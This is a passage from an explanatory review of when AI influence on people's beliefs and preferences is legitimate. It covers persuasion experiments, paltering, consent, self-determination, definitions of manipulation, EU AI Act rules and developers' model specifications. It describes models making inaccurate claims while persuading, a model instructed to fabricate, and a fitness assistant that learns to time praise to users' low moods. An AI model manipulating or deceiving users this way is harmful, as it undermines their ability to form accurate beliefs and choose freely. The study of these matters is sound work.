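In fact-checking, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of some openly available models. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share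 of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The false claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak evidence because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but both results suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. If so, a developer who rewards persuasion may get a system that violates the weak form, even if the developer never rewards falsehood.

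Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later compared models with human persuaders in a series of experiments with 6,923 participants. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made the models write at human speed and length, the number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

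Across 13 experimental conditions, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and differences in the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

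Neither study traced a change of attitude to a change in a particular belief. The 2026 paper points out that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone could then come to support a policy without remembering, or even believing, any of the claims. The results fit the idea that information changes preferences by changing beliefs, but don't establish it.

They do suggest that users can't enforce the weak form themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions on subjects such as physics and probability. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned to distrust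 the assistant that was always wrong. Users get no such feedback on most political and personal questions.

### Misleading with true statements

A system can mislead without saying anything false. A feed could show Bob true reports of past government cover-ups and leave out the many investigations that found nothing. Using true statements to create a false impression is usually called paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes omission, which withholds relevant truths, from pragmatic distortion, which misleads through framing, emphasis or implication. Even the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can affect how people interpret them, according to research cited in *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this sort of distortion.

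Paltering probably explains part of the effect that remained in the truth-constrained experiment. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, the model raised belief in the theory it was promoting by 5.1 points. They warn that paltering may be especially hard to counter because fact-checkers have no false claim to flag.

One reply is that belief preservation concerns what people end up believing, not the sentences they read. Each report about a cover-up may make Bob's belief about one event more accurate while making his general belief about the present less accurate. The feed fails if $\mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}$ includes that general belief, but passes if the designer lists only the individual events. The reply therefore works only if the designer measures the conclusions people draw, which is harder than checking claims one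 at a time.

Selective disclosure can also influence someone who fully understands it. Economists study this under the name Bayesian persuasion, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to AI. Suppose that 30 of every 100 supplements work and that Alice buys one only if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of working. Without more information, she buys none. A seller's assistant chooses a test that all 30 working supplements and 30 of the 70 useless ones pass, and tells her these pass rates. A supplement that passes has a 50% chance of working, so Alice buys all 60 that pass.

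The assistant has told Alice only the truth, and her average Brier error across all 100 supplements falls from 0.21 to 0.15. For the 70 useless ones alone, it rises from 0.09 to about 0.11. The verdict therefore depends on whether the examiner averages her error over all the supplements or looks only at the one she is considering. If the examiner averages, the weak form permits the test, even though the assistant designed it to sell as many supplements as possible.

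Every summary leaves something out, so banning selection would not work. A designer could instead require that people end up believing roughly what a fair sample of the evidence would support. This would rule out the cover-up feed, but someone would have to decide what a fair sample is.

### Preferences that change without beliefs

Suppose Alice's assistant never misinforms her but mentions burgers whenever she is hungry. She may come to want them more without changing her beliefs. Kanwal and Tran review evidence for several ways preferences can change like this. People favour a medical treatment more when a description gives its survival rate instead of its death rate, though the probabilities are identical. After choosing between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more. The recommender that shortens people's attention spans need not tell them anything false either. Preferences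 could also change this way in a conversation where the system isn't trying to persuade anyone.

Some methods of influence that seem to bypass beliefs do change them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most associated with getting people to accept an answer to a factual question. A belief test would detect flattery that works this way, but not flattery that only makes someone enjoy an assistant's company and want more of it.

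The political experiments give some reason to think that information matters more than these other routes, at least in a single conversation, since the instruction to use facts worked better than every other strategy. They are weak evidence about a feed that someone looks at every day for years. Even in one conversation, it can be hard to tell the routes apart. In another 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to give people concrete facts about what donations to Save the Children achieve. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and the model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But participants also rated the model higher than the fundraisers at stirring emotion and at getting them to commit step by step, so the facts may not explain the whole increase.

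It seems better to admit that belief preservation covers only some kinds of influence than to widen "belief" to include judgements such as "a burger is worth it". Under the wider definition, almost every change in preference would count as a change in belief, and the condition would need a standard for whether burgers are worth it. Kanwal and Tran in effect accept that belief preservation is limited by adding four other constraints, including the influence bound, which applies to a shortened attention span whatever the user believes.

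### Deciding what counts as error

The weak form needs someone to say which beliefs are mistaken. For many factual claims this is feasible. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated fact-checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. It is harder when the facts are still coming out. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump when the debunking conversations took place, and the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution than it does with older theories. An examiner could reasonably judge such conversations by the evidence available at the time, which supported suspending judgement. But a company or government that controlled the standard could label an inconvenient suspicion an error, and some conspiracies turn out to be real. Kanwal and Tran advise applying the constraint cautiously where reliable evidence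 is limited.

The inequality also covers only factual error and excludes moral disagreement. This avoids making a developer the judge of its users' morals, but it leaves a large gap, because the inequality doesn't apply if an assistant persuades someone that eating meat is wrong or that loyalty matters more than fairness. Some of the preferences people care about most rest on moral beliefs like these.

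Combining the two forms could fill the gap. A system could then correct factual beliefs but would have to leave moral ones alone. But learning facts can change moral views. Someone who learns how farms treat pigs may decide to stop eating pork, and a rule against any change in moral belief would forbid telling them about it. The rule could instead forbid only changes in moral belief that do not come from more accurate factual beliefs. An assistant could then describe the farms but not argue that the treatment is wrong, even if the user asked for the argument. To enforce the rule, an examiner would also have to find out whether the description itself or the way the assistant presented it changed the user's mind.

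## Consent and self-determination

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the best arguments against eating pork, finds them convincing and stops eating it. Few people would object, since the user wanted to hear the arguments and could have ignored them. More would object if the assistant had caused the same change by adding the arguments, unasked, to months of recipes. Some conditions for legitimate influence therefore depend on how a change came about, whatever its size or result. They require that the person consented to or directed the change, or they rule out manipulation.

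### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Preference change can happen without anyone intending it. People tend to like activities they find easy, so a feed can give someone a taste for short videos just by making them the easiest thing to watch.

Under this proposal, a permissible change to someone's preferences respects both their meta-preferences, about what to want, and their preference-change preferences, about how they come to want it. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character are permissible, while induced addiction and subliminal messages are not. Franklin and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that people who are unaware of the process that gave them a preference can't correctly understand why they have it.

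They also draw on advice to people who design choices for others, such as engaging people's capacity for reflection and not putting obstacles in their way for the designer's benefit. They conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. But what people have reason to prefer may differ from what they do prefer. For example, a smoker might be delighted if someone tricked her out of smoking. A system that has to respect her actual preference about methods may then trick her, but if it has to respect the preference she has reason to hold, somebody else has decided which methods she should accept.

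In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, making it one of the features they disliked most. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. Some of the other 82% may also object to such influence but not have thought to mention it. Some respondents would accept behavior they otherwise objected to if the user requested it, for example saying that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

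### How a recommender could find out

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to methods that penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from a baseline. Some users welcome these shifts, and measuring the shifts cannot show which users do. The recommender would have to know what users think of their own preferences.

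| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad to feel this way | "Righteous pleasure" | "Righteous hatred" |
| Would rather not feel this way | "Guilty pleasure" | "Guilty hatred" |

Two people may watch the same reality shows for the same number of hours, one happily and the other wishing to lose the taste. A recommender that learns only from viewing records can't distinguish between them. It also can't detect what tastes people would like to have in future. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that never shows him a mushroom recipe fits his present taste and helps to keep him stuck with it. Ashton and Franklin count this as a bad outcome, along with changing people in ways they don't want.

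Their main suggestion is preference-change consent. The recommender would predict how an item would change the user and ask whether the user is comfortable with that before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's contents, though not about its effects on them. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could reply that this doesn't match their tastes, and the system would then treat the viewing that led to the inference as an anomaly.

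Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Meta could simply ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They warn that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with some of these meta-preferences, and that respecting certain others may be unethical. An example of the latter is a user's wish to become more hostile towards a minority.

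Because one video hardly changes anybody, a user who is asked for consent before each one could reasonably agree every time and still end up, after a thousand videos, with tastes they would have refused at the start. It would be more informative to tell users what a year of the feed usually does to people like them and ask whether they want that. But this requires a good forecast, and a company with a model that can forecast how a feed will change people also has much of what it needs to manipulate them.

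Kanwal and Tran review research showing that the preferences people express depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Whoever designs the consent screen therefore has some control over how many users consent. Consent also means little if the only alternative is to give up a service that people need for work or school.

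Kanwal and Tran think the demands on a system should grow with its influence. For consent, this would mean asking people about the companions, tutors and feeds they use every day, and sparing them constant questions about systems whose effects are slight and brief.

### Changing the preferences that give permission

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their proposal by first changing the user's meta-preferences. Suppose a user likes gambling videos but wishes he didn't. The recommender asks to show him some essays about how silly it is to feel guilty about harmless fun, and he agrees because he has no objection to essays. A month later he no longer minds his taste for gambling videos, and when the recommender asks whether he would like more, he says yes.

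They say nobody knows how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. This stability gives some protection against a recommender that finds the strategy by accident. It is less reassuring about an assistant that talks to someone every day for years, because small changes could add up to a large one.

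One could also require the system to respect preferences about meta-preferences. The gambler might object to anyone tampering with his sense of guilt, for example. But the system could influence that objection too, and most people have no opinion beyond a few levels. Holding the recommender to the meta-preferences he had at the start would stop it from exploiting him, but it would also lock him into them if he later had good reason to change his mind. Consulting an idealised version of him doesn't help either. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual idealising conditions, such as calm reflection and full information, themselves express meta-preferences, and that some people think their true preferences emerge at emotional moments.

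Combining consent with an influence bound that applies only to meta-preferences might be a better safeguard. With the user's permission, the recommender could then change what he watches, but it could do little to change whether he gives that permission.

### Self-determination

The researcher Nora Ammann starts from the process of change rather than preferences about it. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 series of posts, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. A fair election can legitimately produce a bad government, and a legitimate change can likewise leave someone with bad values. Ammann avoids judging the result because a change of values also changes the standard by which the person would judge it.

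She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects there is something in it he hasn't yet grasped. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, and there is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so if Elsa's case is objectionable, the reason must be how she changed.

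Ammann's criterion is the degree of self-determination, which includes the ability to slow, stop or redirect the change. Daniel could have given up at any point. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something's value. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave. Consent at the beginning is therefore not enough. Likewise, someone who accepts an app's terms of service has not agreed to everything the app later learns to do.

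In a third case, Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about its joys, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. Finley didn't set out to change, the company's commercial interests influenced which videos they saw, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged or trapped them. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

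Most real cases probably resemble Finley's, so a designer would want a more definite answer. If passive exposure counts heavily against a preference change, much of ordinary upbringing looks suspect, as it did under a ban on bypassing reflection. If it counts for little, the recommender's influence is mostly acceptable. Ammann says her account is provisional and that she wants to test it on parenting and education.

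The criterion gives a reason to treat Bob differently from the personal trainer's user. Someone who hires a trainer, asks it to push them when they are tired and can silence it at any time has largely directed the change. Bob made no such request. But if he had sought out conspiracy content because he suspected some of it might be true, and could have stopped whenever he liked, his conversion would resemble Daniel's and self-determination would permit it. Epistemic integrity would still count against a feed that showed him falsehoods.

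### Preventing legitimate change

Ammann also claims that a system can wrong people by keeping them as they are. She first considers a society that arbitrarily stops people from pursuing new interests and ways of life. Most people would call it authoritarian, even if its members were content, because it denies them the freedom to shape their own lives. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to discover their mistakes and change their minds.

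An AI system could restrict that ability without forbidding anything. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, which describes what happens when people replace a rich value with a simple measure. What people value guides what they notice. A student who starts out caring about learning and then concentrates on grades pays less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which grades measure poorly. The student is then also less likely to notice that grades leave something out, and so less likely to correct for it.

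Ammann expects AI to worsen value collapse because it applies a fixed measure more thoroughly than people do. Someone reading job applications may notice an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. A system that ranks candidates by the firm's existing criteria would pass over that candidate, and the firm would not discover its mistake. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on a man's known tastes makes him less likely to find one that changes those tastes. Ammann grants that measures help people compare and combine information from different settings, and she says only that value collapse tends to happen, not that it must.

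A system doesn't necessarily wrong people by failing to help them change. A music service that plays only what Daniel already likes, for example, doesn't stop him from going to concerts. But a therapy chatbot that locks its user into unhealthy patterns of thought actively hinders change. A ban on all influence would rule out both that chatbot and a music service that introduces Daniel to jazz at his request. Ammann's criterion forbids only the chatbot, which seems right.

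### Changes that a person cannot stop

One reader objected in the comments that some acceptable changes leave no room for correction. The reader imagined a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. A person might endorse a change in advance, and a wiser, better-informed version of them might too, even though nobody could halt it once it began. The reader thought such a change would be acceptable even though it would be illegitimate by Ammann's standard.

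Ammann acknowledged this point and restated it more generally, saying that people are sometimes better off if they can commit to continuing for a certain time. But she doubted that there is a single idealised self to consult, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She also conceded that her criterion rules out some good changes. For example, it forbids pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, unless the process lets people back out. She would accept that loss because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

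Alice's first request, that her assistant refuse any later request for unhealthy food, is a commitment of this kind. If the assistant keeps refusing, she can't correct course through it. If it gives in at once, she has no way to bind herself, and binding oneself is also a way of directing one's life. Self-determination supports both of her requests, and the criterion gives no way to weigh them. A time limit would help. The assistant could refuse for a day and then comply if she still wanted the restriction lifted, which would let her change her mind without letting a craving undo her decision. This wouldn't work for a craving that returned every evening, and it would be useless for a change that is irreversible from the first step. Irreversible changes require protection beforehand, through good information and a real chance to refuse.

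Another reader rejected the premise that people's values legitimately change. This reader argued that people do not want to change the values they hold for their own sake, and that Ammann describes changes in the means to those values. On this view, Daniel always valued something like beauty and merely found a new source of it. But the reader admitted that real people are confused about their values and do not separate ends from means well. A system allowed to revise only the means would therefore struggle to tell them from the ends, and would still need some rule about how it may influence the means.

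### What counts as manipulation

Franklin and colleagues exclude manipulation, and Ammann lists it among the things that went wrong for Elsa. But researchers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether an ordinary case counts can depend on the definition. For example, a fitness assistant praises its user after every run. Its developers trained it to increase the number of runs that people record, and it has learned that praise works best on evenings when a user feels low. The user has come to enjoy running, and she knows that the app praises people but not how it times the praise.

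*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting them. If an app praises users when they feel low, the praise is open, but its timing is covert and takes advantage of their mood. The timing is manipulative if somebody intended this. It would stop being manipulative if the app explained it, because people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide.

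Critics reply that people can manipulate through open flattery or guilt. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed. They also accept that a greater benefit can sometimes justify manipulation. They regard placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria as plausibly manipulative, but don't conclude that cafeterias must stop doing it. Likewise, the benefit to the user's health might justify the timing of the praise.

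The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and Ashton and Franklin agree. Many weaknesses persist even when people know about them. For example, a countdown on a shopping site can hurry shoppers who know why it is there. Benn and Lazar think it is enough that someone changes a person's behaviour by undermining that person's ability to choose in ways that advance his or her own goals. Suppose a woman has injured her knee and wants to rest, but praise from a running app keeps her running. That is manipulation even if the app has explained exactly how it works. If she wants to run more and the praise helps her do it, their condition probably isn't met, even if the app keeps the timing of the praise secret. Susser and colleagues think manipulation must be hidden, so they would call the secretly timed praise manipulation but not the praise the app had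 explained.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also drops the requirement of secrecy and describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". The fitness assistant is careless in at least one obvious sense, because its training rewarded recorded runs regardless of whether the user had earned the praise or should have been running at all.

Much of the work on chatbots still treats secrecy as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. The company's purpose therefore matters, and the case for calling an assistant manipulative is much stronger if the user thinks it aims to improve her fitness when it actually aims to renew her subscription. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the middle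 position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, since more of one usually means more of the other, but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They identify four components that definitions use and describe the difficulties with each.

- **Incentive.** The system has an incentive if influencing the person raises its reward in training. The fitness assistant has one, because praise changes the user's mood and the better mood leads to more recorded runs. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.
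- **Intent.** A system has intent in their sense if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind like a person's. If the user's low evenings moved from Sundays to Wednesdays and the praise moved with them, that would be some evidence of intent. A single well-timed compliment would not.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking her is an unreliable test, because people misunderstand such systems and a leading question may prompt them to say yes.
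- **Harm.** On one account that they cite, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The praise harms the user with the injured knee but probably not a healthy one. In politics, people would dispute which changes are harmful.

Intent is especially hard to establish for a learned system, since the developers may never have thought about low moods. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for it: the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effects. The fitness assistant may not be manipulative if the test is the designers' intention, but it probably is if the test is foreseeable effects, because a developer who rewards recorded runs can expect the system to find whatever makes people run.

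Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They count an influence as persuasion if people are aware of it and meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they are aware of it and do not assent. This account of coercion seems wrong. Their paper also cites a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. A user who knows why an exercise app praises her, resents it and is still moved to exercise has other options, so nobody has coerced her. Benn and Lazar's definition of manipulation can cover her case, which is a reason to prefer it to one that requires covertness.

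Carroll and colleagues say that covertness prevents people from consenting to influence, but accept that someone could meaningfully ask a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. Suppose the runner asks her assistant to motivate her by whatever works without explaining how, because knowing would spoil the effect. She has agreed to covert influence in general without knowing about any particular instance. Susser and colleagues could still call the timing manipulative and then ask whether her request justifies it. By Ammann's criterion, much depends on whether she can end the arrangement, and to do so at the right time she would have to notice that it had stopped serving her.

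## Rules already in force

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules about influence while researchers still disagree about which condition makes it legitimate. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned one kind of influence since 2 February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

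### The ban on harmful manipulation

The ban covers a practice only if all of the following conditions hold. Someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

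The European Commission counts a technique as subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. This covers much more than images that flash by too quickly to notice, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had recommended almost the same definition. The fitness assistant that praises its user when she feels low might meet it, because she doesn't know how the assistant times its praise. The timing might also count as purposefully manipulative, because it exploits her low moods.

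Telling her about the timing would not necessarily make it lawful. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people know about but cannot resist. This is consistent with Benn and Lazar's view that manipulation need not be hidden.

The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so the ban can apply to manipulation nobody intended, for example if a system learns to manipulate from its training data or because manipulation earns it good ratings. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, an authority would not have to prove what the fitness company intended. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour if the company took suitable precautions. This exception would more easily cover a chance compliment than timing that the assistant learned because it worked.

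Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. True statements may also be deceptive, because the Commission takes EU consumer law as a guide to what distorts behaviour, and under that law accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

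Judging whether people made a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" requires a baseline, and the Commission's guidelines use two. The baseline is what people would normally have done without the technique in the case of manipulative techniques, and what they would have done without the interaction in the case of deceptive chatbots. The first baseline is more lenient toward honest systems, because an assistant that changes someone's mind, even greatly, with good arguments has used no forbidden technique.

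An authority will usually consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. It can consider the effect on a particular individual instead if the manipulation is highly personalised, as the timing of the praise is. It can act before the effect occurs if there is enough evidence that the system could produce it.

The last condition is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider meant to promote good health. The runner with the injured knee would have a case if the praise was likely to cause lasting damage, but not if it only made her sore.

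Bob would probably have no case. A feed that turned him into a conspiracy theorist might be deceptive and change his decisions about what to watch, but false beliefs and new tastes are not in themselves significant harm as the Commission describes it. The ban would apply if the feed was also likely to lead him into violence or ruin him financially.

### What the ban lets through

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission says persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about the system's aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them judge it for themselves. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

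This description combines disclosure with something like epistemic integrity, but a system can fall short of it without breaking the ban. In the Commission's view, the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs some temporary discomfort. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the smokers agreed to the techniques. The Commission also permits companion chatbots whose human-like design makes users more engaged, provided they are not likely to cause serious harm such as unhealthy dependence. In most of the cases that divide researchers, a system likewise changes what people want without causing serious harm.

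Consent is only a secondary consideration in these rules. In the Commission's example, a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and its users freely choose it. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 exempted approved therapeutic uses from the ban on subliminal techniques if patients gave specific informed consent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* objected that companies might claim the exemption just by mentioning therapy in their terms of service. The final article has no such exemption, but *Recital 29* protects medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, which may require explicit consent, for example.

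Legislators have since added a full consent requirement to another part of Article 5, but it covers consent to being depicted, not to being influenced. According to the law firm William Fry in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), from 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent.

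Some manipulation that Article 5(1)(a) permits is illegal under other laws. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so a shopping assistant that tricks people into small purchases could break it. But consumer law protects people as buyers, so it would do little for someone whose political views a chatbot had changed.

### Behaviour or preferences

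The ban protects behaviour and decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that it should expressly protect preferences too, by banning systems that purposefully and materially distort them. When a system learns what people like, it changes how it treats them. This changes how they behave, and their behaviour in turn changes what they like. A system may therefore distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, and regulators who look only at behaviour may see nothing wrong in the meantime.

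The paper discussed the 2023 draft, and the European Commission's reading of the final text partly meets its concern about delay. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely but has not yet occurred, and the Commission says the timing of the harm does not matter, giving addiction-like behaviour as an example. A regulator who could show that a feed was slowly giving teenagers a dangerous compulsion would not have to wait for injuries before acting. The Commission also counts forming opinions and beliefs among the abilities a technique can impair.

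The paper's objection is stronger where no identifiable harm follows. Suppose a feed makes its users care less about their friends and more about status. They make different choices for the rest of their lives, but no single decision causes significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply even though the users may have been wronged.

There is still a good case for the narrower rule. A regulator can document purchases, messages and hours of use, but has to infer preferences from what people do or say, and a happy viewer can leave the same record as a reluctant one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* makes the inference harder by defining preferences to include unconscious and automatic processes that produce liking or disliking. Under that definition, a company could face a very large fine over a mental process that its users could not report. The Commission says that the prohibitions in Article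 5 should be interpreted narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and leads to the Act's highest fines.

A ban on distorting preferences would also need a standard for what counts as distortion. Teachers, advertisers and campaigners all try to change what people want, and a broad ban might deter honest persuasion. The requirement of harmful behaviour avoids much of this dispute but leaves out many real changes in preferences.

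The difference in proof is smaller than it first appears, since the ban already relies on predictions about likely behaviour and on psychological harm, which the Commission admits is hard to measure. Still, the narrower rule seems right for a ban with heavy penalties. Evidence about preferences would fit better into duties to assess risks, where an uncertain finding can lead to more testing or a design change. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create, and providers of the most advanced AI models must address harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

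### Disclosure

Disclosure is the condition that people know about an influence while it is happening. It can require a company to reveal that a system is an AI, that it is trying to change the person, how it does so, or whose interests it serves. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to reveal that a system is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated, and companies have had to label deepfakes. Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

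This rule is easy to check, and it prevents a machine from passing for a friend or relative. It does much less to limit influence in general. Alice knows that her assistant is an AI, and it still soothes her. Debunking conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the effect of the arguments does not depend much on who people think is making them. The European Commission accepts that a labelled chatbot may still distort people's behaviour, and says that Article 5 may then apply.

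Article 50 requires a chatbot to identify itself, but Alice would learn more if the company also told her that its training rewarded the assistant for keeping her satisfied.

### Enforcement

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it. One possible reason is that responsibility is split among regulators. Ireland, for example, planned to divide the prohibitions among its central bank, media regulator, data protection authority and workplace relations body.

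Enforcement of the Act widened in August 2026, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over sexual images linked to its Grok chatbot, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. Until an authority or court decides a case under Article 5(1)(a), the Commission's non-binding examples remain the main guide to how much harm counts as significant.

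### Rules written by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. These documents are not laws, but their rules on influence apply whether or not the user comes to serious harm.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The constitution's honesty rules also forbid paltering (creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing).

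Anthropic's constitution also uses reflective endorsement. It accepts that users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Claude has to judge what a user would endorse, and the self-validation objection applies if months of conversation with Claude have shaped what that user would endorse. The honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere statements, so Claude may write a persuasive essay on request.

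OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own through manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also requires the assistant to avoid flattering users and to present information objectively by default, though a user can still ask for a one-sided argument. These rules most resemble a condition about accuracy. The assistant may help with political persuasion aimed at a general audience, but not with content designed to manipulate particular people or groups. The model has to judge when emphasis becomes selective. A rule against agendas is also poorly suited to cases where a user gradually comes to prefer the assistant's company to other people's without the assistant aiming at this.

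Both companies have published some information about compliance. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include results on flattery and deception in simulated conversations. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had begun testing its models with prompts based on the Model Spec's principles. These tests examine what a model writes but don't measure how its users' preferences change.

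| Rule | What it inspects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The technique, its effect on decisions and the resulting harm | Manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50, on chatbots | Whether users know that they are dealing with an AI | Influence by a chatbot that identifies itself |
| Anthropic's constitution | How Claude influences people and whether it could comfortably say so | Honest argument that changes what people want |
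| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whether the assistant is accurate and free of an agenda of its own | Persuasion that users request, and gradual changes that nobody aims at |

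## Two experiments in which conversations with AI moved what people wanted

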